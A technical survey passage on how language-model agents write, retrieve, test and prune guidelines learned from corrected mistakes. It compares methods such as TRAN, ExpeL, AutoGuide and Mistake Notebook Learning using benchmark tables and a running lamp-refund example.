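With GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and GPT-3.5 as student, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 59.6%. When the prompt already contained worked examples, it rose from 61.1% to 63.6%. Removing the question-level principles generally did more harm than removing the task-level ones, so the specific advice was probably more useful. Collecting more mistakes didn't help much. On a logic benchmark, a store of 3,000 entries gave about the same accuracy as one of 500.

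*Mistake Notebook Learning* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups errors by subject instead of cause. A model sorts each batch of questions into narrow subjects, then writes one note for each subject from the failures in it. The system keeps the new notes only if they improve the results on that batch.

They also tested what happens without grouping. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model that wrote its own notes, the results in per cent were:

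| | No notes | Notes from single errors | Notes from grouped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 91.8 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| Database questions | 19.1 | 22.1 | 27.7 |
| Correct steps on websites | 11.5 | 12.7 | 15.2 |

On mathematics, the model did worse with notes from single errors than with no notes. Grouping fixed this, but it also cut the guidance in each mathematics prompt by more than half, so some of the benefit may come from shorter prompts.

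Allard and colleagues got good results with guidelines drawn from single runs, which seems to conflict with this result. Their agent used a stronger model, and many of its guidelines described how particular tools behave, which a single run can reveal. A single wrong answer to a mathematics problem reveals much less about what the model tends to get wrong.

The size of the gain also depends on the model. The notes made no difference to the competition mathematics score of Qwen3-Max, a much stronger model that already scored over 90%. The largest gain was on the database questions, where DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 24% to 64%. This large a gain suggests that a few repeated errors accounted for much of the low score.

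### The lamp refund under each method

The table shows an example of the guideline each method might produce from the lamp refund. The wording is invented, but it follows each method's format and level of detail.

| Method | What the writer has to work from | Possible guideline |
|---|---|---|
| TRAN | This one error | If a customer paid partly with a gift card, then return that part to the gift card. |
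| SALAM | The wrong refund and the correct one | Identify every payment method before working out a refund. |
| RICP, task level | Errors with the reason "overlooking details" | Read the complete record before acting on it. |
| RICP, question level | Mistakes on similar refunds | Check whether the order had more than one payment. |
| ExpeL | This run and a successful retry | Gather all relevant information before taking a final action. |
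| AutoGuide | The step where the two runs split | On the order summary page, open "Payment details" before clicking "Refund". |
| Mistake Notebook Learning | Several failed refunds with mixed payments | Divide a refund in the same way as the original payment. Do not use this for orders with one payment. |
| Experiential Reflective Learning | The full record of this run | When I am about to issue a refund and have seen only the order summary, I must open the payment record and refund each method separately. |

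TRAN's rule is correct but narrow. It would not help with an order paid for partly with loyalty points, and the agent might not notice the gift card. ExpeL's rule covers both cases and thousands of others, but it gives the agent little guidance. AutoGuide's rule is the easiest to follow, but it would be the first to fail if the shop redesigned the page. The note from Mistake Notebook Learning has about the right scope, but the system could write it only after several customers had received the wrong refund.

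### What a usable guideline contains

A full entry for the lamp refund could have four parts:

- Condition: the agent is about to issue a refund and has seen only the order summary.
- Action: open the payment record and return each amount to the method the customer used.
- Reason: the summary leaves out gift cards.
- Source: the auditor's correction of the lamp refund, with its date and a link to the run.

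The condition keeps the agent from applying the advice where it would do harm. AutoGuide's results on the shopping tasks are the most direct evidence for stating the condition explicitly. The condition can also include exceptions. In a preprint, Su and colleagues require every note to warn where its strategy does not apply, and to include a summary of the mistake, the right approach, corrected examples and a reusable strategy.

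The action should be something the agent can do and a person can check. Allard and colleagues' prompt gives "I should be more careful with files" as a bad guideline. The good version tells the agent that whenever it doesn't know a file's location, it should search for the file before trying to read it.

Including the reason for a guideline helps in cases that its condition doesn't cover. If the shop later adds gift cards to the order summary, the reason shows that the guideline is out of date. But long explanations can lower accuracy. When Wang and Li added the assistant's full analysis to the prompt, Flan-T5's accuracy on stereotype questions dropped from 85.3% to 80.0%, because the model tended to produce a similar analysis instead of an answer. Current models are less likely to make this mistake, but a one-sentence reason is usually enough.

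The source of a guideline matters most when a correction turns out to be wrong. If the auditor later reverses the decision on the lamp, someone has to find every guideline based on that decision. The wording of a general rule such as ExpeL's doesn't show where it came from, so the store has to record the origin separately. Allard and colleagues keep the original task and its outcome with each guideline.

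### Wrong labels and false causes

A well-written guideline can still rest on a wrong verdict about whether the agent succeeded. Allard and colleagues tested this by withholding the pass-or-fail signal, so that the agent had to judge its own runs. It judged only 70% of them correctly, and its later success rate was 51.2%, compared with 56.1% when it received the signal and 48.3% without guidelines. Su and colleagues also rely on a model's verdicts for their agent tasks, and they warn that checking each update can't remove the judge's systematic errors, because the same judge does the checking.

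Even with a correct verdict, the model can attribute an error to a plausible but wrong cause. In one experiment, TRAN relabelled every tweet that contained a hashtag as offensive, then let the model learn from its mistakes. One of the rules the model wrote was that a review with a "controversial" hashtag is likely to be offensive, which makes more sense than the true rule but is wrong. The model's accuracy on the relabelled tweets rose only from 16.8% to 26.5%, but exceeded 80% when it was given the true rule.

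TRAN's check on new rules could not reject this false rule. If the model considers a tweet's hashtag controversial, the rule corrects the model's answer for that tweet and so passes the check. Passing shows only that a rule would have prevented one error, and many different rules can do that.

Published examples of good guidelines have the same weakness. Wang and Li illustrate their method with a question about the date one month before March 12, 2002. The model first answers February 11, 2002, and then April 12, 2001. The assistant suggests that the model may have misunderstood the phrase "1 day later". That could explain the first answer, but the second has the right day and the wrong month and year.

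In an example from Allard and colleagues, the agent failed a task that included emailing dinner guests. It first addressed the email to the guests' names, got an error, looked up their addresses and sent it successfully. The analysis still lists the first attempt as the direct cause of the failure. That is doubtful because the agent had recovered. However, the benchmark compares runs with a reference solution and might have penalised the extra call. The resulting guideline, to look up addresses before sending an email, is good advice either way, but if something else caused the failure, the store contains nothing about it.

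The most reliable way to test a suspected cause is to rerun the task with only that step changed. *HPFA* (2026) describes an earlier system, AgenTracer, that gets its training labels by replaying some runs this way and planting faults in others. Rerunning a task works in a simulation but seldom in a live shop. If a model attributes several errors to the same cause, that is weaker evidence, because it can give the same wrong explanation for all of them.

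Often the easiest way to get a better guideline is to explain the cause of the error in the correction. HPFA cites earlier findings that models have difficulty locating their own reasoning mistakes but revise their answers more accurately when told the cause. If the auditor adds that the order summary never displays gift cards, the model still has to infer how widely the lesson applies, but not why the agent missed the gift card.

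## How does the agent find the right guideline for a new input?

A guideline is useful for a new input if the agent does better with it than without it. Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, writes this for a question $q$, a stored lesson $e$ and a memory $M$ as

$$\Delta(e; q, M) = R(A(q, M, e)) - R(A(q, M, \varnothing))$$

where $A$ is the agent's answer and $R$ is its score. To calculate this difference, a system would have to run the agent with and without each guideline, and it would already need to know the right answer. So systems estimate usefulness instead, and most of them do it by similarity. If a guideline, or the case behind it, resembles the new input, they assume it will help.

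The lamp guideline tells the agent to refund each payment method separately. Suppose a new customer asks to buy a lamp with a credit card and a gift card. The request shares many words with the corrected case, but it is a payment, so the guideline doesn't apply. The active and passive share sales were misleading in the same way. Another customer cancels an order for shoes bought partly with loyalty points. That request shares almost no words with the lamp case, but the agent could easily make the same mistake.

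*Jetriever* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a user mentions thinking of getting a cat and the relevant stored conversation is about lilies, which are poisonous to cats. Letting a model write its own search queries doesn't fix this, because the model would have to connect cats with lilies before it could search for lilies. When the useful memory shares words with the question, however, few methods do better than similarity search. In one comparison that *Jetriever* cites, keyword search over chat logs outperformed every embedding method.

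The main options are:

| Method | Mechanism | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load everything | Put every guideline in every prompt | Longer prompts | Irrelevant advice distracts the agent |
| Search with the original input | Compare embeddings or words | Very low | Finds the same topic instead of the same fault |
| Search with a general form | Have a model rewrite the input first | One short model call | The rewrite drops a detail that matters |
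| Match the current state | Describe the agent's situation before each action | Model calls at every step | The description matches no stored condition |
| Have a model choose | A model reads and scores the stored guidelines | One long model call | The store outgrows the prompt |
| Let the agent browse | The agent reads file names and opens some files | A few extra steps | Vague names, or the agent never looks |
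| Check conditions | Use a guideline only if its stated conditions hold | Extra checks | Withholds guidelines that would have helped |

### Loading everything

The best-controlled tests of loading every guideline involve the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session, such as AGENTS.md. Developers describe a project, its tools and its conventions in these files.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 software projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files written by a model lowered it by 2%, but both differences could be due to chance. The model-written files increased costs by 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. The agents did respond to the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times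 per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared loading the whole file with letting the agent open separate topic files when it needed them. The share of successful runs was:

| Agent | No file | Whole file | Topic files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

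The experiment had only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, so it would often have missed even a 30-point effect. For two of the three projects, the topic files also held far more text than the original file. But one result suggests how such files can help without changing the success rate. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per run without the file, 2.4 times with the whole file, and 1.7 times with topic files.

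Project descriptions are not lessons from corrected mistakes, so these studies are weak evidence of how well a list of guidelines would work. Allard and colleagues tested this more directly by giving their phone agent random selections from the guidelines it had written during practice. Its success rate peaked at 53.8% with about 40 to 60 guidelines, compared with 48.3% with none, and fell as they added more. An agent may therefore not need to search a short list, but it probably needs to search a long one.

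### A test of searching with general forms

*A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) comes closest to directly testing generalising before retrieval. Its store holds 78 records of a scripted agent doing household chores in ALFWorld, the text simulation that Reflexion also used. For the task of cleaning a salt shaker and putting it in a drawer, a good search should find a record of cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet.

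Krishnan used 18 queries about objects that appear in the records and 18 about objects that don't. Six methods each retrieved five records per query. GPT-5 then graded every retrieved record from 1 to 10 on whether it followed the same procedure as the query. Records graded 6 or higher counted as relevant.

The main score is mean average precision. For each relevant record in a ranked list, it takes the share of records up to that point that are relevant, then averages these shares. If the first and third records are relevant and the second is not, the score for that query is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. The results were:

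| Method | Text it compares | Familiar objects | New objects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined embedding | Details plus summary | 0.844 | 0.592 | 30% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | Words, with rare ones weighted more | 0.815 | 0.469 | 42% |
| Detailed embedding | Task, objects and actions | 0.794 | 0.565 | 29% |
| Word overlap | Share of words in common | 0.780 | 0.456 | 42% |
| Action embedding | Actions only | 0.756 | 0.488 | 35% |
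| Summary embedding | Procedure without object names | 0.754 | 0.671 | 11% |

GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which reduce a record to something like "locate item, heat item, place in storage". They ranked last on familiar objects but first on new ones, where keyword search fell from second place to fifth. Object names may be useful clues when they recur but misleading otherwise. An agent that handles the same products every day might therefore do better with the details left in.

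The reversal is encouraging for generalise-then-retrieve, but the evidence is thin. Each group has only 18 queries, and some of the figures look odd. For summaries, the reported share of new-object queries with a relevant record in first place is 0.69, but the nearest possible values with 18 queries are 0.67 and 0.72, unless Krishnan averaged several runs. The main score also appears to count only the relevant records among the five retrieved, so a method that finds one relevant record and ranks it first would get a perfect score even if it missed ten others.

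The store also held fewer relevant records for some of the new-object queries. That could explain part of every method's drop, but it doesn't easily explain the reversal, since all six methods faced the same queries. To fix the imbalance, Krishnan built a second test with 336 records and 40 queries, where each query had at least eight relevant records in the store. The test compared only two formats, and embeddings of actions together with the agent's observations scored 0.79, while embeddings of actions alone scored 0.72. Krishnan left out summaries because of the cost of generating them, so the second test didn't check the most interesting result.

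GPT-5's grades are another weak point. When people labelled 200 of the retrieved records, their agreement with GPT-5 was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People often saw some use in records that GPT-5 rejected. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, so its criteria for similar procedures influenced both the method and the grading.

Finally, the benchmark measures whether a search finds similar procedures, but no agent attempted a task with the retrieved records. The summaries might not have raised task success, since Huang and colleagues found that much better retrieval from rule libraries sometimes left accuracy unchanged. The records are also cases, which may not behave like guidelines.

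Other systems generalise further. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), a model removes names, the app and the purpose of a step before the system groups similar lessons. For example, "Retrieve Spotify password for john.doe@email.com" becomes "Retrieve service account credentials". A lesson about logging in to one app can then help with another, provided that both apps handle logins the same way.

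### Setting a threshold

A search returns a ranked list, and the system has to decide where to cut it off. Suppose four of the stored guidelines would help with the cancelled shoe order. The search returns eight guidelines with these similarity scores: 0.94 (useful), 0.91 (not), 0.88 (useful), 0.86 (useful), 0.81 (not), 0.79 (not), 0.74 (useful) and 0.71 (not).

| Minimum similarity | Retrieved | Useful | Precision | Recall |
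|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.85 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 8 | 4 | 50% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 retrieves the last useful guideline but also three useless ones. This is worthwhile only if the useful guideline helps more than the three useless ones hurt.

Taking the top four would give the same result here as a threshold of 0.85. But if nothing in the store fits and the closest guideline has a similarity of only 0.72, the threshold returns nothing, while the top-four rule still returns four guidelines. Many systems, including Guideline Learning, apply both limits.

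A similarity threshold that works in one system can be useless in another, because embedding models produce different distributions of similarity scores, and rewriting the text also changes the scores. Guideline Learning used thresholds above 0.9. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025), which removes the specific parameters from a request before matching it to earlier ones, reached an F1 of 0.97 at a threshold of 0.75. Builders have to tune the threshold on their own data, ideally by measuring task success.

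### Having a model choose

A language model can read the guidelines themselves and judge whether they fit. In Allard and colleagues' system, GPT-5.2 reads the new task, breaks it into likely steps and scores the stored guidelines from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring ones go into the agent's prompt. Their success rates, in per cent, were:

| Guidelines retrieved | Embedding search | Chosen by GPT-5.2 |
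|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 53.8 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 53.1 |
| 20 | 53.3 | 56.1 |

The embedding search compared task descriptions, so for a calendar task it found other calendar tasks, but not necessarily ones where the agent had made a relevant mistake. Its best result was no better than the best result from random selection, although random selection used more guidelines to get there. GPT-5.2 did better at every number of guidelines above one. On a test this small, a gap of about three points could be noise, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

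Choosing the guidelines was also cheap. A full test run cost $15.27 without guidelines and $21.40 with them. Of the difference, $1.38 was for choosing guidelines, $2.42 for writing them and $2.33 for running the agent with longer prompts. The method would get more expensive with thousands of guidelines, because the model has to read them all. Allard and colleagues suggest using embeddings to make a shortlist first, but that shortlist could leave out the shoe order's guideline.

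A search at the start of a task can also miss guidelines the agent needs later, so AutoGuide searches again before every action. A model describes the agent's current situation, such as being on a product page, and the program looks up the guidelines stored under a matching description. If there are too many, a model picks the best few. On the shopping tasks, Fu and colleagues measured success rates of 30% with no guidelines, 42% with one, 46% with two, 47% with three and 43% with five. Part of the gain from the first guideline probably comes from the situation description alone. AutoGuide needs several model calls per action, and it doesn't help an agent in a situation the store doesn't describe.

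Another option is to let the agent search the memory itself. In Gallego's *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the memory is a folder of text files. Before writing a response, the agent lists the file names and opens the files that seem relevant. After receiving feedback, it edits a file or creates a new one. Because the agent chooses files by name, a lesson saved under a name like "note_1.txt" is very hard to find.

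Gallego tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a mixed sequence of 12 writing and ethical-reasoning tasks. On the last task of each type, the agent scored 0.78 with feedback and memory and 0.52 without either. This improvement doesn't show that browsing works better than search, because the comparison agent had no lessons to find. The agent had also created only eight files by the end, and Gallego doubts that choosing by file name would work with thousands.

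Larger collections already exist as skills, which are folders of instructions for particular kinds of task. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), an agent loads only each skill's name and description (about 100 tokens per skill) at startup, and reads the full instructions when it chooses to use the skill. This keeps prompts short, but *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) finds that the extra model calls make the agent slower.

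The list of descriptions can itself become too long. In *SkillBrowser*, Ye, Jiang and Guo (2026) varied the number of descriptions the agent could see while keeping the task and the right skill the same. On questions about applying theorems, Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the right skill 71.2% of the time with four descriptions and 7.1% of the time with 512. But in a separate test with 16 skills, the same model identified the right one for over 99% of these questions. This suggests that the agent in the first test often opened no skill at all.

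When the original question was used as the search query, the top five results from the 16 skills included the right one only 29% to 32% of the time for logic questions and one set of mathematics problems. Picking five at random would do about as well. A question may have no words in common with the skill it calls for, because the skill describes a technique rather than a problem. Ye and colleagues get better results by letting the agent start work and then search for what it finds it needs, though agents sometimes don't search when they should.

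### Retrieving nothing

All these methods can still return a guideline that is relevant to the topic and wrong for the task. Li gives the example of advice to answer concisely, which helps with a question about where something happened but can remove the explanation from an answer about why. CAVE-Mem therefore treats using no guideline as a normal outcome. It first answers a question without any stored lessons, then lets a lesson change the answer only if it passes four checks:

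1. The lesson suits the type of text in memory, such as conversations or a novel.
2. The changed answer is still the kind the question asks for, such as a date or a reason.
3. The evidence that the agent found supports the change.
4. Lessons of this type have improved answers in other conversations.

The fourth check estimates the $\Delta$ from the start of this section, using past results in place of the unknown right answer. If no lesson passes, the system keeps its original answer.

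On questions about long conversations, CAVE-Mem with GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 60.4. The best competing system, which reuses no lessons, scored 54.5, and one that reuses lessons without these checks scored 53.9. CAVE-Mem abstained most of the time. On questions about long stories, it changed 16 of 300 answers, and F1 rose from 38.7 to 39.4.

Whether the checks caused CAVE-Mem's gains is less clear. The largest single improvement on the conversations came from a step that chooses between candidate answers. In one of the tests on Wikipedia questions, CAVE-Mem led by 2.2 points even though its lessons hadn't changed any answers, so something else must have caused that lead. CAVE-Mem also edits finished answers to questions, which is easier to control than advising an agent that is about to take thirty actions.

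*Learning When to Remember* (2026) gives coding agents a controller that decides whether to insert each retrieved memory into the prompt, because a bad memory could affect every later step unnoticed. When the controller could not abstain in ambiguous cases, its rate of wrong insertions rose from 0% to 17.5%. A controller that never inserted anything would also score 0%, so abstaining is useful only if the controller still inserts enough helpful memories.

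When the agent sees a guideline also matters. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a second agent that watches the first and decides at each step whether to remind it of something. On customer-service tasks, this worked better on average than showing the first agent the whole memory at every step.

Explicit conditions make these decisions easier. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) stores, with each memory, a list of situations in which to use it and a list of those in which to avoid it. *Learning by Doing* (2026) has the agent read a short description with conditions of use before it loads a skill, since a search by topic can return a skill whose preconditions aren't met. For the lamp guideline, whenever the agent tries to issue a refund, a program could check whether it has opened the payment record, without comparing any text. The program would flag the cancelled shoe order but not the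 customer buying a lamp. But few guidelines have conditions this easy to check, and someone has to write the program.

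## How are harmful guidelines detected and removed?

Retrieval can keep a bad guideline out of one prompt, but the guideline stays in the store and may appear in a later one. To remove it, a system needs evidence about the guideline itself. Some systems collect this evidence while the agent works, and others test each guideline before storing it.

### Keeping a record of use

Guideline Learning keeps a record for every guideline, because the model reports which guideline it relied on for each answer. Pang and colleagues turn the record into a discard score:

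$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{N_{\text{hit}} - N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{retrieve}}}$$

$N_{\text{retrieve}}$ is the number of times guideline $r$ appeared in the prompt. $N_{\text{hit}}$ and $N_{\text{wrong}}$ are the numbers of times the model cited it and answered correctly or incorrectly, respectively. After each pass through the training inputs, the program deletes guidelines that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0, it deletes any guideline that the model cited in more incorrect answers than correct ones.

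Suppose the program retrieves a guideline 10 times and the model cites it 6 times, giving 4 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The score is (4 − 2) / 10 = 0.2, so the program keeps the guideline. But if the model would have got 5 of those 6 answers right without the guideline, then the guideline reduced the number of right answers from 5 to 4. The score doesn't reflect this harm because it only counts results with the guideline.

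The opposite mistake happens on hard inputs. If the model would have got 1 of the 6 right without the guideline and gets 2 right with it, the score is (2 − 4) / 10 = −0.2, so the program deletes a guideline that doubled the number of correct answers. The score therefore partly measures how hard the inputs are. It also depends on the model accurately reporting which guideline it used, which Pang and colleagues found GPT-3.5 struggled to do.

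Discarding guidelines recovered only 3.3 of the 17.2 points of guideline accuracy lost by using automatic labels, and with samples of 50 guidelines, a difference that small could easily be chance. Pang and colleagues don't report whether discarding guidelines improved the agent's answers.

The effect is probably weak partly because the program grades answers against the same faulty labels that produced the bad guidelines. When the original input comes up again on the next pass, the guideline leads the model to the wrong label, and the program counts that answer as correct.

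### Votes and changing confidence

ExpeL instead has a model read records of past runs, during which it can vote for or against rules already on the list. Each vote raises or lowers a rule's count, and ExpeL removes the rule when its count reaches zero. Voting adds little computation because the model is reading the records anyway. However, the agent made those runs before it had the rules, so the votes are not evidence of what happens when an agent follows them, and a rule that sounds sensible but has no effect can keep receiving votes.

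Votes and scores also need to reflect how much evidence supports them. A plain success rate ranks a memory that worked once in one attempt above one that worked 97 times in 100. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by representing each memory's usefulness as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. Its two parameters represent the evidence for and against the memory. With no evidence, both are 1 and the curve is flat. One success gives an average of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24, while 97 successes and 3 failures give 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

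BEAM rates memories with a small trained model rather than success counts alone. The model reads the current task and a memory, then predicts the two parameters of that memory's probability curve, so the same memory can rate highly for one task and poorly for another. BEAM draws a random value from each curve and selects the memories with the highest values. Memories with little evidence have wide curves, so they are sometimes selected. A memory with a bad record stays in the store but seldom reaches the prompt.

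BEAM also compares the agent's results with and without a given memory, which the discard score does not do. After a task, it reruns the task several times, leaving out a different memory each time. A memory gets credit if the agent succeeds with all the memories but fails without that one, and blame if the agent fails with all of them but succeeds without that one. In the example above, such reruns would have revealed the five answers the model could get right unaided.

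These reruns take a lot of compute, since a prompt with five memories needs five more runs. They can also miss useful memories. If two memories give the same advice, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear useless. BEAM's training target reduces this problem by also counting how often the agent succeeded with the memory present.

Xu and colleagues tested BEAM on five reasoning and programming benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average score was 48.2% without memory, 48.7% with a system that learns one value for each memory from past results, and 53.4% with BEAM. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 48.6%, 49.4% and 54.6%. Some of BEAM's lead comes from another feature, which writes a new summary of the retrieved memories for each task. BEAM also needs some training, because only the agent's own model is frozen.

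### Rerunning a batch with the new guidelines

Mistake Notebook Learning tests its notes before storing them. It answers a batch of 16 questions with its current notes, writes new notes from the failures, and answers the same questions again. If more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, it keeps the update. Otherwise it goes back to the old notes.

Su and colleagues measured the effect of adding this check to notes written from grouped errors. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on school mathematics, 0.7 points on database questions (about one question out of 185) and 0.4 points on website steps. The check more clearly reduced the amount of guidance in each prompt, by 47%, 18% and 67% respectively. It may therefore be most useful for keeping out notes that only add text.

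Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *M2Note*, apply the same method to models that answer questions about images. They tested it on visual mathematics (MathVista), questions from many academic subjects (MMMU) and general questions about images (MMStar). Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Notes | MathVista | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 73.2 | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| | Unchecked | 76.2 | 65.7 | 62.7 |
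| | Checked | 77.3 | 68.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | None | 78.0 | 77.9 | 68.3 |
| | Unchecked | 80.4 | 77.0 | 69.6 |
| | Checked | 80.1 | 79.7 | 69.4 |

The MMMU results are the best evidence that the check keeps out harmful notes. Compared with using no notes, unchecked notes lowered both models' scores and checked notes raised them. On the other two benchmarks, the check helped the smaller model but lowered the larger model's scores by 0.3 and 0.2 points, which is probably noise.

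### How often does a useless update pass?

A model often gives different answers to the same question on different runs, so its score on a batch can improve by luck. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and an update has no effect. If the runs before and after the update are independent, the second run scores higher on a 16-question batch 42% of the time. Li and colleagues describe their rule as keeping only improvements, but their formula also accepts ties, so the useless update would pass 58% of the time.

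The table extends this calculation to larger batches, and to updates that change the model's true accuracy. It shows how often the second run scores higher:

| Questions in the batch | Accuracy falls to 60% | Accuracy stays at 70% | Accuracy rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22% | 42% | 68% |
| 100 | 6% | 47% | 94% |
| 400 | under 1% | 48% | over 99% |

Larger batches are much better at separating good updates from bad ones. They don't help reject useless updates, because ties become less likely as the batch grows. Useless updates pass nearly half the time at any batch size. Su and colleagues' mathematical argument for larger batches covers only beneficial updates.

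These figures overstate the problem for Mistake Notebook Learning, which sets the model to give its most likely answer every time, so most answers stay the same unless the prompt changes. But adding a note changes the prompt, and even an irrelevant note can alter an answer.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps out useless updates by requiring more than a bare improvement. It counts how many questions an update fixes and how many it breaks, then calculates how likely a split at least that favorable would be by chance. If fixes and breakages were equally likely, eight changes would include at least five fixes 36% of the time, so five fixes and three breakages are not enough. Eight fixes and no breakages would happen only 0.4% of the time, so that update passes. SAGE can also count each breakage more heavily than each fix, and it limits the share of solved questions that an update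 may break.

Wang and colleagues tested this on edits to a skill document, a longer set of instructions for a frozen agent. They compared SAGE with a rule that accepts any edit that raises the average score, across five benchmarks and four models. SAGE's final score was higher in all 20 combinations. With DeepSeek-V4 on a mathematics benchmark, edits accepted under the average rule made the agent fail 36.5% of the questions it could already solve, and SAGE cut this to zero. This is strong evidence that comparing averages alone lets through edits that do a lot of harm.

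A strict test also rejects many good updates when the batch is small. With 16 questions and a 5% limit on passing by chance, an update that raises true accuracy from 70% to 80% would pass only about 7% of the time. A builder who wants a strict test therefore needs more questions or several runs of each. *EvoMoSkill* (2026), which improves a set of skills for an agent, repeats its evaluations. With a single run instead, eight of nine test scores fell and one stayed the same.

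Even a strict test becomes less reliable if the system keeps using the same questions. If 20 useless updates each have a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) identifies this reuse and ordinary noise as reasons that worse updates pass simple tests. The damage can carry into later rounds because each new update builds on the last accepted version.

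### Testing on other tasks

A more basic weakness of a batch rerun is that it tests the guideline on the same questions it came from. For example, a guideline that tells the agent to return $30 of an $80 order to the gift card would fix the lamp refund every time but would be wrong for almost any other order. More reruns or a stricter statistical test wouldn't catch this.

When Su and colleagues gave their agent a second pass through its database training questions, its accuracy on new questions fell from 28.1% to 23.2%, even though it answered 62.1% of the training questions correctly. The check on updates didn't prevent this because it accepted them based on whether they improved results on their own batch. Su and colleagues now use a single pass.

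*Agent Memory Distillation* measures how much a result can shrink when the overlap is removed. In this system, a stronger model completes tasks and writes memories from its successes, which a small model then uses. The main experiments test the small model on the same tasks that produced the memories. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Agent Memory Distillation*, also ran two stricter tests with Qwen3-4B. One blocked each task from retrieving its own memories. The other built memories from 70% of the tasks and tested the model on the remaining 30%. The success rates, in per cent, were:

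| Test | AppWorld | BFCL V3 | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, no memory | 14.9 | 15.5 | 16.3 |
| All tasks, own memories allowed | 49.4 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| All tasks, own memories blocked | 46.4 | 31.0 | 23.3 |
| Remaining 30%, no memory | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Remaining 30%, with memory | 41.1 | 30.7 | 22.9 |

Blocking a task's own memories left most of the benefit in place, so the memories help with tasks other than the ones they came from. But on BFCL V3, a benchmark of calls to software functions, blocking removed about a third of the gain. On ToolSandbox the scores rose slightly, which is probably noise. Kim and colleagues describe the results with blocking as close to the original ones, which seems generous for BFCL V3.

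The overlap could matter more for guidelines written from corrections, because a correction often includes the right answer. In Guideline Learning, every guideline contains the label of the input it came from. Near-duplicate tasks can cause the same problem. AppWorld's 168 test tasks are variants of 56 scenarios, so an agent that can't retrieve memories from the task it is solving may still retrieve them from a close variant. A stricter split would put all variants of a scenario in the same set.

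Some published gains don't meet even the looser standard. Su and colleagues describe building their notes for agent tasks on the test set before the final evaluation. They didn't use the correct answers, but the results for website steps are still weak evidence of performance on new tasks. Li and colleagues also updated their notes during the MMStar test, although their MathVista and MMMU notes came from separate questions.

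Checking updates on a separate set of questions before accepting them seems to help. When *EvoMoSkill* dropped this check, eight of nine test scores fell, by 2.5 to 12.2 points, and one rose by 3 points. The final test needs a third set, because the system has already used the second set to choose its updates.

Random new tasks may still miss the situations where a guideline does harm. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, therefore test each lesson on three groups of tasks. For the lamp guideline, these could be:

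- Tasks it should help with, such as a cancelled order that the customer paid for partly with loyalty points.
- Tasks that look similar but need something else, such as a purchase with a gift card.
- Tasks the agent already gets right, such as a refund to a single credit card.

A lesson enters memory only if it helps enough on the first group, rarely fails on the second and does little damage on the third. If it helps but fails in one identifiable kind of situation, the system narrows its condition once and retests the lesson. This step came from an earlier finding by Tang and colleagues that many harmful lessons were sound rules whose conditions were too broad.

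With this method, only 3.6% of the lessons that entered memory were harmful. However, it needs many runs for each lesson and tasks whose results a program can check. A shop could build automatic checks for refunds, but testing advice about writing a tactful email would be much harder.

A guideline can also become harmful after it passes testing. Tang and colleagues record each guideline's later failures and stop retrieving it if there are too many. Changing the model is another reason to test guidelines again. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-Plus the notes that the smaller model had written for itself, its MMMU score fell by 1.1 points, although its other two scores rose slightly.

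### Limiting the damage

No test catches every bad guideline, so some systems also limit the effect a bad guideline can have. The mildest way is to ask the model to judge each guideline before using it. M2Note prompts the model to state whether a guideline is applicable, partly applicable or irrelevant, and to use only the parts that apply. Compared with following the guidelines directly, this raised five of six scores by 0.4 to 2.8 points and lowered the sixth by 0.2.

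A program can also block actions. In *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), an agent learns rules from failed household tasks in ALFWorld. The rules go into the prompt as advice, and a separate program checks every action the model proposes against a set of constraints. If an action breaks one, the agent tries again or falls back on a safe action. On 74 new tasks, the agent succeeded 87.8% of the time with the rules alone and 91.4% with the check added, a difference of about three tasks.

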